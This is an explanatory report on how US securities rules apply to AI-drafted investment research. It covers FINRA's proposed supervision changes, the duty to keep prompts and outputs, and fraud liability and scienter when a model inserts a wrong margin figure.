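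*Matt Collins Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* supports FINRA's proposal but asks whether a firm must look at every item to decide how risky it is when an employee produces a large volume of AI-generated content, or may rely on a documented sample. The proposal doesn't answer this question.

Suppose a firm's model sends 10,000 messages, 100 of which contain a serious error. A reviewer who later checks 500 at random can expect to find five of the bad ones, but customers will have already received all 100. Sampling is much better for estimating how often the model fails, though the estimate is imprecise. If the reviewer found no errors in the 500 messages, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or about 60 bad messages in 10,000. That may be tolerable for reminders about account fees, but it probably isn't for buy and sell ratings.

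Arroyave is more concerned about the reviewing model. Once a firm relies on that model, it becomes part of the firm's controls, and he fears it could "fail quietly" while the firm satisfies the rule on paper. He would require the firm to keep records of how it validated the model and which version examined each message, check how often the model misses problems or raises false alarms, and name a person responsible for it. He also wants humans to review ambiguous or slang-heavy language by default, because he thinks current models can't judge it reliably. He offers no test results for that claim, and recent models handle slang well enough that the claim needs evidence. The error rates he wants firms to measure would be a better basis for deciding which language a model can review.

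FINRA wrote Rule 3110's principles for people, but they also help with supervising model-drafted research. Supervisors may delegate parts of correspondence review to unregistered staff, but they remain ultimately responsible and must make sure that the staff do the work properly. A supervisor who relies on software should expect to be held to the same standard. The rule also bars people from supervising their own work, which suggests by analogy that a firm shouldn't let a model approve its own draft. A second copy of the same model is hardly more independent, since it is likely to misread a table in the same way.

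### Comments on the proposal and its status

Working supervisors have practical reasons to welcome the change. Sean Mannello, who supervises advertising at the brokerage Osaic, says in *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* that the current rule often demands the same review for communications with very different levels of risk. ICFDT (2026), a body that issues credentials in derivatives and AI oversight, also supports the plan but thinks firms won't know how to apply the factor on preparers' qualifications. It argues that when a model writes the text, the relevant qualifications are those of the person who validated the output or supervised that step, and that the firm should record who that was. ICFDT discloses that it would profit from a rule that gave weight to credentials, but its point about naming the validator still holds. Naming that person would stop a firm from treating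 whoever typed the prompt as the preparer.

A year before this proposal, when FINRA was asking about its rules in general, NASAA (2025), the association of state securities regulators, wrote that any modernisation should be "narrow and targeted" and should put investor protection first. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, likewise asked FINRA to make stronger investor protection the priority. The proposal would replace a fixed approval duty with each firm's own judgement, which is not a narrow change, so it is open to objection on these grounds. FINRA concedes that oversight of some communications may fall, but it expects no material loss of protection because the content standards would stay the same and firms would remain fully responsible for meeting them.

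The comment period closed on 11 September 2026. To change the rule, FINRA has to file a proposal with the SEC and win its approval. Almazora (2026), in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*, reports that the SEC has approved a separate recent amendment to Rule 2210 that will let broker-dealers share targeted returns. That amendment leaves the duty to approve retail communications in place, and a firm that relaxed its reviews because of Notice 26-14 alone would break the current rule.

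## Which prompts, drafts and outputs must be kept?

If the manufacturer note goes out with the wrong margin, an examiner will want to know where the 14.2% came from. The analyst may have typed it into the prompt, the model may have generated it without a source, or the software may have retrieved it from a document. The source of the figure affects who broke which rule, and a few months later only the firm's records are likely to show it. The recordkeeping rules clearly require the firm to keep the published note, but they are much vaguer about the material used to produce it.

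### What a broker-dealer must keep

The main rule for broker-dealers is Exchange Act Rule 17a-4, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) as *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*. Paragraph (b)(4) requires a firm to keep the communications it receives and copies of those it sends, with "any approvals thereof", if they relate to its "business as such". This includes internal memos and messages, and anything covered by FINRA's rules on communications with the public. The firm must keep them for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place.

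The phrase "business as such" has been in the rule since 1961 without a definition, according to the law firm Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*. FINRA's *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations* (2025), which prints official interpretations beneath the paragraphs they explain, has none under (b)(4). The vagueness matters less for research than for many other messages, because publishing research is plainly part of the business of a broker-dealer with a research department. Prompts are difficult to classify because the rule doesn't define "communications" beyond adding sales scripts and certain recorded calls to the term.

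Other paragraphs require a firm to keep written agreements relating to its business for three years, which arguably include its contract with the model's vendor. The firm must also keep each compliance or supervisory manual until three years after it stops using the manual. If a manual told analysts to compare a model's figures with the filing, the firm must keep that version even after revising the instruction.

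A firm that stores records electronically must either use a format that nobody can overwrite or erase, or keep a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion so that the original can be recreated. It also needs a backup or similar safeguard, and it must be able to give examiners any record immediately. These requirements apply only to material that already counts as a record, so they don't by themselves oblige a firm to keep the editing history of an unfinished note.

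FINRA's own rules largely build on the SEC's. Rule 4511 requires members to store their records in the formats that Rule 17a-4 allows, and to keep FINRA records for six years if no other retention period applies. Rule 2210 requires records of retail and institutional communications to include the dates of use, the name of any principal who approved the item, and information about the source of any statistical table, chart or graph. If the manufacturer note includes a table of margins, the firm has to record where the table came from. Listing the model as the source would be a poor answer, and finding a better one would require checking the filing.

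FINRA's amended proposal on performance projections called for similar records of a projection's source. When a model makes the projection, a useful record would include the model's name and the data and assumptions behind the projection. The requirement would probably matter more for marketing material than for research, because Rule 2210 already permits price targets in research reports under separate conditions.

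### What an investment adviser must keep

Advisers follow Rule 204-2, set out in eCFR's *Books and records to be maintained by investment advisers*. The rule lists the subjects of communications that must be kept, instead of relying on the phrase "business as such". An adviser must keep written communications it sends or receives about any recommendation or advice it gives or proposes to give. It must keep them for five years from the end of the fiscal year in which the last entry was made, with the first two years in its office.

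An adviser must also keep a copy of any bulletin or similar communication that it distributes to ten or more people outside the firm. If the bulletin recommends a particular security without giving reasons, as when a model sends clients only the word "buy", the adviser must also keep a memorandum of the reasons. Asking the model for the reasons afterwards is as unreliable as asking it to explain a valuation.

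Rule 204-2 also requires an adviser that publicises the performance of its accounts or recommendations to keep the internal working papers needed to show how it calculated that performance. A firm that advertises the returns on its model's stock picks should therefore be able to produce the picks and the calculation.

Kitces, a website for financial advisers, recommends, as a way to stay compliant, keeping the prompts and outputs from any material use of AI. This is sensible, but it goes beyond the text of Rule 204-2, which has no general duty to keep everything that contributed to a recommendation.

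### Is a prompt a communication?

As of July 2026, neither the SEC nor FINRA had said which prompts, drafts and outputs firms must keep, according to *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) by the law firm Duane Morris. FINRA's lawyers have asked the SEC a closely related question, whether AI output is a record, according to Smarsh's account of FINRA's 2025 conference. Smarsh sells archiving software, so it has an interest in firms keeping more.

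Skadden lawyers Kumayama, Michael and colleagues (2024) argue in *How and When SEC Recordkeeping Rules May Apply to AI-Generated Content* that model-generated text that stays inside the application is probably not a communication a firm must keep, because the retention rules cover communications the firm sends or receives. The text becomes a communication when someone emails it or posts it in a chat. They were writing about meeting summaries and drafting tools in Zoom and Microsoft software, but the reasoning applies equally well to a research draft.

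Diamond and Sheridan's *AI Prompts and Responses* gives arguments for and against keeping prompts. In favour, it suggests that a prompt is an indirect communication with the AI company's employees, who maintain the system and sometimes review what users type. This argument is too broad, because it would also cover search-engine queries, which go to an outside company but which few people would call correspondence. It would also mean that a prompt sent to a vendor counts as a communication, while the same prompt sent to a model on the firm's own servers might not.

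Diamond and Sheridan support the argument that a prompt is a message to somebody by citing *United States v. Heppner*. That February 2026 ruling held that documents sourced from an AI system had lost any claim to attorney-client privilege. They reason that this could happen only if people could view the material. But giving confidential information to an outside company can endanger privilege even if no employee reads it, so the ruling is weak evidence for the argument.

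They also cite FINRA's answers on advertising, which treat a chatbot's output as a communication. Those answers concern text that a firm makes available to investors. They give the firm good reason to keep what its customer chatbot writes, but they don't settle whether it must also keep an analyst's private exchange with a drafting tool.

Their argument from the purpose of the rules is more persuasive. Prompts can show what an analyst knew and how carefully she worked. If she asked the model to "make the case for a buy" before anyone had opened the filing, that prompt would be strong evidence that the rating came before the analysis. A firm can hide that evidence by deleting its prompts.

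Still, Rule 17a-4 doesn't require firms to keep everything that would help an investigator. It expressly covers working papers for capital calculations and internal audits, but not for research. That omission favours the Skadden lawyers' reading, at least for a prompt that only the analyst and the software have seen. A prompt typed into a shared workspace is different because colleagues may read it as a message.

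### The traces of one report

Suppose the analyst asks a model to write the note on the manufacturer. The software retrieves the annual filing and an email from the company, and the model writes three drafts. She emails the last one to the supervisory analyst, who replies with comments, makes a few edits directly in the document and approves it. The firm then publishes the note.

| Trace | Does Rule 17a-4(b)(4) cover it? | Reason |
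|---|---|---|
| Final note | Clearly | The firm sent it to clients |
| Approval | Clearly | The rule includes approvals of communications sent |
| Emailed draft and comments | Clearly | They are internal messages about the firm's research |
| Email from the company | Clearly | The firm received it |
| Edits made directly in the document | Arguable | The analyst may read them as a message, but nobody sent one |
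| Prompt and the two unsent drafts | Arguable, though probably not | They passed only between the analyst and the software |
| Public filing the software retrieved | Probably not | The firm looked it up, and nobody sent it |
| Model version and settings | Probably not | They describe the software |

Two firms could do identical work but have different recordkeeping duties, because those duties depend heavily on whether one person sent something to another. If the supervisory analyst corrected 14.2% to 11.4% in a shared document without comment, his edit would be less clearly a record than an email asking a colleague to make the change, though it would be just as useful as evidence.

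Anyone can download the filing again later, but that wouldn't show which passages the software gave the model. If the software supplied only the page on one division, the 14.2% may be that division's margin, and the passage would explain the error better than the prompt or the finished note.

Prompts are even harder to recover when employees use their own accounts. Diamond and Sheridan imagine a compliance officer who drafts a supervisory procedure with his personal ChatGPT account and keeps no record, and FINRA then asks who wrote it. If an analyst drafted research at home in the same way, her firm would have no log to produce. Diamond and Sheridan suggest that cautious firms restrict business use of AI to approved platforms that preserve both prompts and responses.

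### Other reasons to keep the logs

When the SEC adopted Regulation AC, it wrote that it expected broker-dealers to have records documenting "the process they followed in producing each research analyst certification". This statement is a weak basis for a charge because it appears in the paperwork estimates, in a passage on public appearances, and not in the rule itself. But its wording covers every certification, including one that software attaches automatically.

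The record for a note drafted by a model could be short. It would show which version the analyst received, which figures she checked, and when she authorised the certification, but it needn't contain every prompt.

FINRA's 2026 oversight report addresses prompts more directly, suggesting that firms log prompts and outputs and track which model version they used. The suggestion isn't binding, but a firm that ignored it would have less evidence to show an examiner who asked how the 14.2% figure got into the research.

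Storage costs are a poor reason not to keep logs. By the SEC's estimates, keeping a megabyte of text for every research report that broker-dealers produce would take no more than a terabyte or two a year, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. AI agents that read hundreds of documents would produce considerably more text, but still a manageable amount.

Firms have good reason to hesitate before keeping prompts, drafts and outputs, because examiners and investors' lawyers may ask for them. A careless prompt can look bad in a lawsuit. But these records can also protect an analyst, for instance by showing that she asked for the margin from the annual filing and the model misread the table.

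### Why a saved prompt may not reproduce the output

A firm that keeps only its prompts cannot rely on running them again to recover the original output if a question comes up. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then usually picking one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different text.

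Suppose the model gives the correct margin 95% of the time. An investigator who reran the prompt once would probably see 11.4%, and might wrongly conclude that the analyst had changed the number. Even ten independent reruns would all give the correct margin about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60).

Firms can often reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token. The output can still vary, because the vendor's computers process many users' requests together and may add the same numbers in a different order. The resulting rounding differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable, and the text that follows may then differ too.

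To reconstruct how the software produced an output, a firm needs to keep that output together with the full input and the model's version and settings. Besides the analyst's prompt, the input can include the firm's standing instructions, earlier messages in the conversation and any documents the software found at the time. Running the prompt again later may not reproduce the output, because the vendor may have updated or retired the model.

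Rule 17a-4 has a provision for certain reports that firms use to look for unusual activity in customer accounts. Firms must keep these reports for 18 months or be able to produce them on request. If a recent system change makes it impossible to reproduce a report in any format, the firm must instead produce a record of the parameters it used to generate the report. This provision doesn't apply to research, and it would work poorly for AI-generated research because even a complete record of a language model's settings may not be enough to reproduce its output.

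### Off-channel messages and the Arete ruling

Firms have reason to worry about an undefined recordkeeping duty because the SEC has imposed large fines for missing records. Between December 2021 and January 2025 it brought about 100 actions over "off-channel" messages, business messages that employees sent through personal texts or apps such as WhatsApp and that their firms didn't keep. Choe and Patrone (2026), lawyers at Milbank, put the fines at more than $2bn. SIFMA puts them at more than $2.2bn, according to FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules*.

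The SEC's current leadership dislikes this campaign. Paul Atkins, now its chairman, has publicly criticised it, and two commissioners argued in a 2024 dissent that firms seemed to have no achievable way to comply. Diamond and Sheridan think the present SEC is unlikely to seek large fines over unsaved prompts. That is reasonable, but a later SEC could take a different view of prompts a firm deleted today. FINRA has also continued to act, and in January 2026 it fined one broker-dealer $750,000 over off-channel messages.

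The courts may not share the SEC's doubts. In a case against the broker-dealer Arete Wealth Management, the SEC alleged that representatives used text messages to conceal their solicitation of investors for an oil and gas offering that turned out to be a fraud. Arete argued that the phrase "business as such" was unconstitutionally vague, and cited the commissioners' own criticisms. In February 2026 a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss the recordkeeping charge, writing that for now "the rules say what they say" and finding that the texts concerned basic broker-dealer business, such as soliciting customers.

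The ruling doesn't decide whether a prompt is a communication, because it came early in the case and concerned messages between people. But it weakens the argument that a firm can discard messages about research because they don't relate to its "business as such". The judge also let the SEC pursue representatives for aiding the violation, inferring that because they knew the firm banned texting, they knew nobody would keep the messages. If prompts turn out to be records, an analyst who switched to a personal chatbot to avoid her firm's logs could face a similar charge.

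### Proposals to narrow the rules

In its *Proposal for Modernizing Communications Retention Rules* (October 2025), the industry group SIFMA asked the SEC for a uniform three-year retention period for communications, two years shorter than advisers' current period. SIFMA also wants to abolish the undertakings that outside storage providers must file with regulators and that some cloud companies refuse to give. Abolishing them could matter to a broker-dealer that wants a vendor to keep its official records of prompts.

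SIFMA's most important request concerns what firms must keep. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, SIFMA wants to narrow the rules considerably, arguing that they were originally meant to preserve formal, written messages to clients about substantive business. SIFMA also objects that the SEC has applied strict liability, under which a firm's good-faith efforts to comply don't excuse a missing message.

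The case for narrowing the rule is strong for casual messages, which employees now send in quantities nobody foresaw in 1961, but weaker for records of how research was reviewed. If the rule covered only formal client messages, firms would have to keep the manufacturer note but might not have to keep the email in which the supervisory analyst asked where the 14.2% came from. SIFMA emphasises that firms' supervisory duties would stay the same, but examiners would find it harder to tell whether firms had carried them out.

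Asset managers want changes too. In a joint letter on 1 May 2026, the Investment Company Institute (ICI), which represents investment funds, and the Investment Adviser Association asked the SEC to update the advisers' rule for modern technology. ICI's *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026) calls the earlier penalties against asset managers "vastly disproportionate".

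ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reports that the SEC has put two recordkeeping proposals on its agenda, both with a target date of October 2026. One would clarify or remove the phrase "business as such" in the broker-dealer rule. The other would amend the advisers' rule and could clarify which communications advisers must keep, according to the law firm Proskauer's *SEC 2026 Agenda Key Takeaways for Investment Advisers and Investment Companies*. Sidley notes that the SEC has labelled both "deregulatory". Neither proposal appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the current rules still apply and it isn't known how either would treat AI.

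Choe and Patrone cite a February 2026 speech in which the director of the SEC's investment management division acknowledged that AI-generated records have made the confusion over electronic communications worse. Panellists quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) said that existing recordkeeping duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work, so firms can't assume they are free to delete records because there is no AI rule.

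To settle whether firms must keep an analyst's prompts, the SEC would have to decide whether typing a prompt into a model is a communication. Clarifying "business as such" would not be enough, because a request for a note on the manufacturer relates to the firm's business under almost any definition.

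## Who is liable when the published analysis is false, and what has been punished?

A firm may have complete records of how the 14.2% margin got into the manufacturer note and still dispute who is liable for it. A fund that bought the shares at $58 after reading the note may want compensation, and the SEC may want to punish someone. Regulators enforce the rules on certification, research and supervision, so an investor seeking compensation under federal law usually has to prove fraud.

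The main fraud provision is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC wrote under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act. It covers conduct connected with the purchase or sale of any security. Paragraph (b) prohibits untrue statements of material fact and omissions of material fact that make a statement misleading, while paragraphs (a) and (c) prohibit schemes to defraud and practices that operate as a fraud. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important, so a margin that changes a recommendation from sell to buy is almost certainly material.

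### Who made the statement?

Paragraph (b) applies only to someone who "makes" the untrue statement. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), investors sued an investment adviser that had helped prepare the prospectuses of mutual funds it managed. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that the maker of a statement is the person or entity with "ultimate authority" over its content and over whether and how to communicate it. The Court compared someone who drafts a statement for another to a speechwriter, since the person who delivers a speech controls what it says.

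Like a speechwriter, a language model can write every word of a note without having any authority over its publication. Under *Janus*, the note is therefore the statement of whoever had that authority.

The broker-dealer most clearly made the statements in the manufacturer note, because it puts its name on the note and decides whether to send it out. Cooley's *Supreme Court Limits 10b-5 Liability to Companies and Company Officials* points out that the Court also treated attribution as strong evidence of who made a statement. This helps a plaintiff suing the analyst, since her name is on the note too. She could reply that her authority wasn't ultimate because the supervisory analyst could block the note. That reply wouldn't cover the certification, which is plainly her own statement, but the certification is true.

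It is less clear whether the supervisory analyst counts as having made the statement. He can stop the note, but he does so on the firm's authority, and clients may never see his name. A court could reasonably decide that he approved the firm's statement without making one himself.

### Passing on someone else's falsehood

A person who didn't make a false statement can still be liable for spreading it. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Lorenzo v. SEC* describes the leading case, which the Supreme Court decided in 2019. Francis Lorenzo, the director of investment banking at a small broker-dealer, emailed investors about a company trying to sell $15m of debt. The emails said the company had $10m in "confirmed assets", although the company had publicly acknowledged that its assets were worth less than $400,000. Lorenzo's boss had drafted the emails and told him to send them.

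Lorenzo therefore wasn't the maker under *Janus*, but the Court held 6–2 that he had violated paragraphs (a) and (c) by knowingly sending falsehoods with intent to defraud. It suggested that liability would usually be inappropriate for people only tangentially involved, such as a mailroom clerk.

Suppose a salesman at the broker-dealer looks up the manufacturer's filing, sees the 11.4% margin, and forwards the note to a client anyway because he wants the commission. He didn't write or approve the note, but his position is close to Lorenzo's. The same would be true of the supervisory analyst if he released the note knowing the margin was wrong. An engineer who keeps the email system running is more like the mailroom clerk.

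Sullivan & Cromwell note that *Lorenzo* may not cover a person who knowingly helps write a falsehood for someone else to publish, because the Court emphasised dissemination. An employee who instructs a model to overstate margins, but has no part in publishing the notes, might therefore not be liable as a primary violator. If someone else committed fraud, the SEC could still charge the employee with aiding and abetting it.

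### The company that supplied the model

These rulings protect most vendors. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *U.S. Supreme Court Limits Scope of Primary Liability Under Federal Securities Laws* reads *Janus* as barring suits for primary violations against outside professionals who draft another party's public statement. An AI company whose model drafts the manufacturer note is even more removed from the reader than those professionals, since its staff may never have heard of the manufacturer. The company also doesn't send the note to investors, so *Lorenzo* doesn't obviously apply.

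Investors also can't sue the vendor for aiding and abetting securities fraud, a limit that *Janus* reaffirmed, according to WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Curtails Ability of Plaintiffs to Hold Secondary Actors Liable*. The SEC can, but it must show that someone else committed a violation and that the vendor knowingly or recklessly gave substantial assistance. Selling a general-purpose model that sometimes hallucinates is unlikely to be enough. If a vendor knew its research product was inventing margins and hid this from the broker-dealer that published them, it would have misled the broker-dealer but might not have assisted any fraud, because the broker-dealer would have published the figures innocently.

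A vendor takes on much more risk if it chooses the companies, generates the notes and sells them under its own name, because it then has ultimate authority over the content and is the maker under *Janus*. Like Lorenzo, the broker-dealer that passes the notes on is then not their maker, and is liable for fraud only if it knows, or perhaps recklessly ignores, that they are false.

Ordinarily, the broker-dealer's best claim against the vendor is probably under their contract. The contract's warranties and cap on damages therefore matter, because clients and the SEC will pursue the broker-dealer whatever the contract says.

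### When an honest "buy" misleads

The margin in the manufacturer note is a statement of fact, but the rating and the $68.16 target are opinions, which courts treat more leniently.

The main authority is *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to care homes, said before a 2005 share offering that it believed its contracts with drug makers complied with the law. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from those drug makers. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that "a sincere statement of pure opinion" isn't an untrue statement of fact, even if an investor can later prove the belief wrong (Los Angeles Times, 2015). The analyst sincerely believed the shares were a buy, so the rating alone doesn't make her liable.

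But a sincere opinion can mislead by omission. According to Proskauer's *Supreme Court Clarifies Liability for Statements of Opinion in Registration Statements*, a speaker can be liable for omitting material facts about the speaker's inquiry or knowledge if those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would expect from the context. One of the Court's examples was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

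Clients have similar expectations of a broker-dealer's price target. A reasonable client would assume that a person or a reliable process had checked the margin against the annual filing. If the analyst only read the model's draft, the note omits a fact about the analyst's inquiry that many clients would want to know.

This theory makes it easier to prove what the analyst knew, because she knew she hadn't opened the filing even though she didn't know that 14.2% was wrong. A plaintiff would still have to show that she was at least reckless about misleading readers, and she could say she trusted that the firm's software had checked the figure. The firm, which chose the software, would then have to explain why that trust was justified.

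In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court interpreted section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers registration statements, the documents companies file before selling securities to the public. The manufacturer note isn't a registration statement. Federal appeals courts have since applied the Court's reasoning to Rule 10b-5, but unlike section 11, that rule requires a guilty state of mind.

When the SEC adopted Regulation AC, it warned that sending investors only a rating could also be misleading if the analysis significantly qualifies that rating. A model that turns a cautious ten-page note into a one-line "buy" alert could mislead investors in this way, even if the note is accurate.

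### What counts as a guilty state of mind

Rule 10b-5 requires scienter, a state of mind that the Supreme Court defined in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. The Court left open whether recklessness is enough, but lower courts have generally accepted that it is. California Corporate & Securities Law's *Can AI Act With Scienter?* quotes a widely used definition of recklessness that excludes even inexcusable negligence. The conduct must be "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care" and must create a danger of misleading investors that the defendant either knew about or must have been aware of because it was so obvious.

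The distance between carelessness and recklessness matters a lot for AI-generated research. Four versions of the manufacturer example show where the line might fall:

| What happened | Likely state of mind |
|---|---|
| The firm's software usually checks figures against the filing, and the analyst trusted it | Innocent or careless |
| The analyst knew nobody had checked the figure, but had rarely seen the model make mistakes | Careless, perhaps seriously so |
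| The software flagged the margin as unsupported, and she published it without looking | Probably reckless |
| She saw 11.4% in the filing and kept 14.2% because she wanted a buy rating | Intentional |

The firm is a separate defendant, but its state of mind is that of its employees, so courts usually look for at least one employee who had scienter. They have occasionally been willing to infer the firm's scienter without identifying anyone. In a 2008 case involving the telecoms company Tellabs, Judge Richard Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million sport utility vehicles in a year when it had sold none. Such a dramatic statement would have needed approval from officials who knew enough to see that it was false. A margin 2.8 points too high in one of a thousand notes is too small an error to support that inference.

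Even if the analyst is innocent, the firm could be liable because of what a research manager knew. Suppose the manager had seen test results showing that a third of the model's drafts contained a wrong figure, and still cancelled the checks to save money. Someone with authority over publication would then have ignored an obvious danger.

### Provisions that punish carelessness

Under some fraud provisions, the SEC doesn't have to prove scienter, only that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that section 17(a)(1) of the Securities Act requires scienter but sections 17(a)(2) and 17(a)(3) do not. Courts have drawn a similar distinction within section 206 of the Investment Advisers Act.

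| Provision | What it covers | State of mind | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | Fraud connected with buying or selling a security | Scienter | SEC and investors |
| Section 17(a)(1) | Schemes to defraud in offering or selling securities | Scienter | SEC |
| Section 17(a)(2) | Obtaining money or property through a false statement in an offer or sale | Negligence | SEC |
| Section 17(a)(3) | Practices that operate as a fraud on a buyer | Negligence | SEC |
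| Section 11 | False statements in a registration statement | None for the issuer; others can defend themselves by proving reasonable care | Investors |
| Section 206(1) | An adviser's scheme to defraud clients | Scienter | SEC |
| Sections 206(2) and 206(4) | An adviser's practices that operate as a fraud | Negligence | SEC |

Most courts don't let investors sue under section 17(a), and advisers' clients can't sue for damages under section 206. Only prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and they generally have to prove wilful conduct.

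Section 17(a)(2) could apply to the manufacturer note, since failing to compare a margin with the filing is easy to describe as negligent, but the SEC must also show that the defendant obtained money or property by means of the false statement, in an offer or sale. The SEC might be able to show this if the broker-dealer was selling the manufacturer's shares, or earned commissions from clients who bought because of the note. The connection is weaker if a fund pays a flat fee for research and buys through another broker, and weaker still for an analyst on a fixed salary.

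The Advisers Act generally doesn't treat a broker-dealer as an investment adviser if its advice is only incidental to its brokerage business and it receives no special pay for the advice. But section 206 would apply to an asset manager if its model put the same wrong margin in an internal note and the manager then bought the shares for its clients. The SEC can therefore punish careless use of research at some buy-side firms more easily than careless publication of it by a broker-dealer.

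### What an injured investor has to prove

To win under Rule 10b-5, the fund that bought the shares must prove that the published margin was false, that the defendant had a culpable state of mind, and that the fund relied on the false margin and lost money because of it.

Suppose the shares fall from $58 to $50 because the whole market drops. A fund holding 10,000 shares loses $80,000, but the wrong margin didn't cause the fall. The true margin was public all along, and the market price of $58 may already have reflected it. Now suppose the note pushed the price up to $61, the fund bought its 10,000 shares at that price, and a correction to the note brought the price back to $58. The fund has a much better claim, but only for $3 a share, or $30,000.

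After the dot-com crash, investors sued Merrill Lynch over its ratings of two internet companies, alleging that the ratings were insincere. In *Lentell v. Merrill Lynch* (2005), a federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of the suit because the investors hadn't adequately connected the alleged insincerity to their losses. An unintended AI error would be harder to sue over than an insincere rating. Investors may have other claims under state law, such as negligent misrepresentation, but the requirements vary by state.

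### Does fraud law fail when no human knew?

Several lawyers and scholars think scienter is badly suited to AI because it requires a guilty human mind. Gina-Gail Fletcher and Michelle Le made a version of this argument before ChatGPT's release, in their law review article *The Future of AI Accountability* (2022). They argue that it is hard to hold programmers liable for what their algorithms do, because the necessary intent or recklessness is difficult to prove. A system that looks for deliberate human wrongdoing may therefore miss misconduct that people commit through an algorithm, or that an algorithm produces without anyone intending it. Fletcher and Le draw on Yesha Yadav's earlier work on automated trading, where one program can distort prices in seconds.

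AI agents strengthen the objection. In "The vanishing defendant", summarised in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), Joe Hall, a partner at the firm, argues that securities law depends on establishing who decided what, and why, and that agents which plan and act for long periods without direction conflict with this requirement. *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, is most concerned with criminal law, where state of mind usually separates innocent conduct from crime. It predicts that prosecutors may rely more on civil statutes.

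The usual reply is that the person who deployed the model can have the guilty state of mind. Gary Gensler, then chairman of the SEC, made this argument in a February 2024 speech, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog as *SEC Chair Speaks on AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law*. He borrowed three categories of harm from a paper by the law professor Robin Feldman and the former SEC commissioner Kara Stein. Programmable harm comes from a model that someone set up to deceive, which is ordinary fraud. Predictable harm comes from a model whose risks were foreseeable, and liability can depend on whether the person deploying it knowingly or recklessly disregarded them. Gensler left truly unpredictable harm partly to the courts, though he thought most opportunities for deception fell into the other two categories.

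The two sides are partly talking about different events. Fletcher and Le look for a person who intended the harmful act, while Gensler looks at an earlier decision to use the model without adequate safeguards. In *AI Governance in the Financial Industry*, Feldman and Stein (2022) explain that the choice isn't obvious because American law generally attaches duties to either individuals or entities, but they regard AI as an activity or capacity that mediates between the two.

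For investment research, Gensler's reply is more persuasive. FINRA has warned about hallucinations, so a firm that publishes unchecked drafts can hardly call a wrong margin unforeseeable, even though nobody can predict which figure a model will get wrong.

A firm isn't reckless just because it could foresee errors, though. Human analysts also make foreseeable mistakes, and no court would call it reckless to employ them. In a fraud case, the court would ask how far the firm's precautions fell below ordinary ones. A firm that checked its figures with decent software and missed one has a good defence. A firm that checked most figures but not the margins behind its ratings may have been only negligent, in which case its clients have no claim under Rule 10b-5. So the sceptics are right about a substantial group of cases, in which the firm was careless but not reckless and an investor who loses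 money has no federal fraud remedy.

*Can AI Act With Scienter?* raises the more severe possibility that using AI to draft disclosure documents is itself reckless. That was easier to argue when chatbots were new. Now that a quarter of FINRA's members report using generative AI, merely using it can't be an extreme departure from ordinary practice, although a whole industry can adopt a practice that later proves careless.

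### Proposals to change who pays

The Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a 2023 Senate bill that didn't pass, would have removed the state-of-mind problem. It would have made anyone who deployed an AI model responsible for the model's acts and their outcomes unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Gensler described this as essentially strict liability, but the exception makes it closer to negligence with the burden of proof reversed. In the manufacturer example, the broker-dealer would have had to show that its checks were reasonable.

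Choudhuri, in *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*, objects that blanket liability would punish people for conduct they couldn't have foreseen and discourage useful innovation. She proposes a sliding scale based on the system's purpose, its autonomy and how closely people supervise it. Strict liability would apply when companies or underwriters use autonomous AI to prepare documents for an initial public offering without meaningful safeguards. Investors would still have to prove scienter when AI only helps draft routine communications from verified historical data under substantial human supervision.

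The manufacturer note falls between the two ends of this scale. A person supervised it, but nobody verified the data, and the parties would dispute whether the supervision was substantial. A sliding scale would direct attention to the right facts, but a firm would struggle to know in advance which standard it had to meet. One answer to Choudhuri's concern about innovation is that when the firm doesn't pay for an error, the client does, and the client had no say in how the firm used the model.

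Others expect the law to focus on companies. Petrin (2026), a law professor, thinks AI doesn't yet transform the duties of directors and officers, but that in the long term it may push corporate law towards holding the company itself accountable, with managers' personal fault playing only a marginal role. According to Davis Polk, Hall wrote in a July article in the same series that the key question will be which system produced an outcome and who put that system into the market. He wants Congress to act promptly so that the SEC doesn't develop the rules through trial-and-error enforcement, as it did with crypto.

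The broker-dealer is the easy answer to Hall's question for the manufacturer note, because it put the system into use and its name is on the result. But a rule based on that answer would lose something Regulation AC was meant to provide, a named person whose career is at risk.

### Analysts who didn't mean what they wrote

The best-known punishments for research have been for insincerity. In the 2003 settlement with the investment banks, the two analysts, Henry Blodget of Merrill Lynch and Jack Grubman of Salomon Smith Barney, agreed to pay $4m and $15m respectively and accepted lifetime bars from the industry. Regulators had emails in which Blodget privately disparaged shares his firm was recommending.

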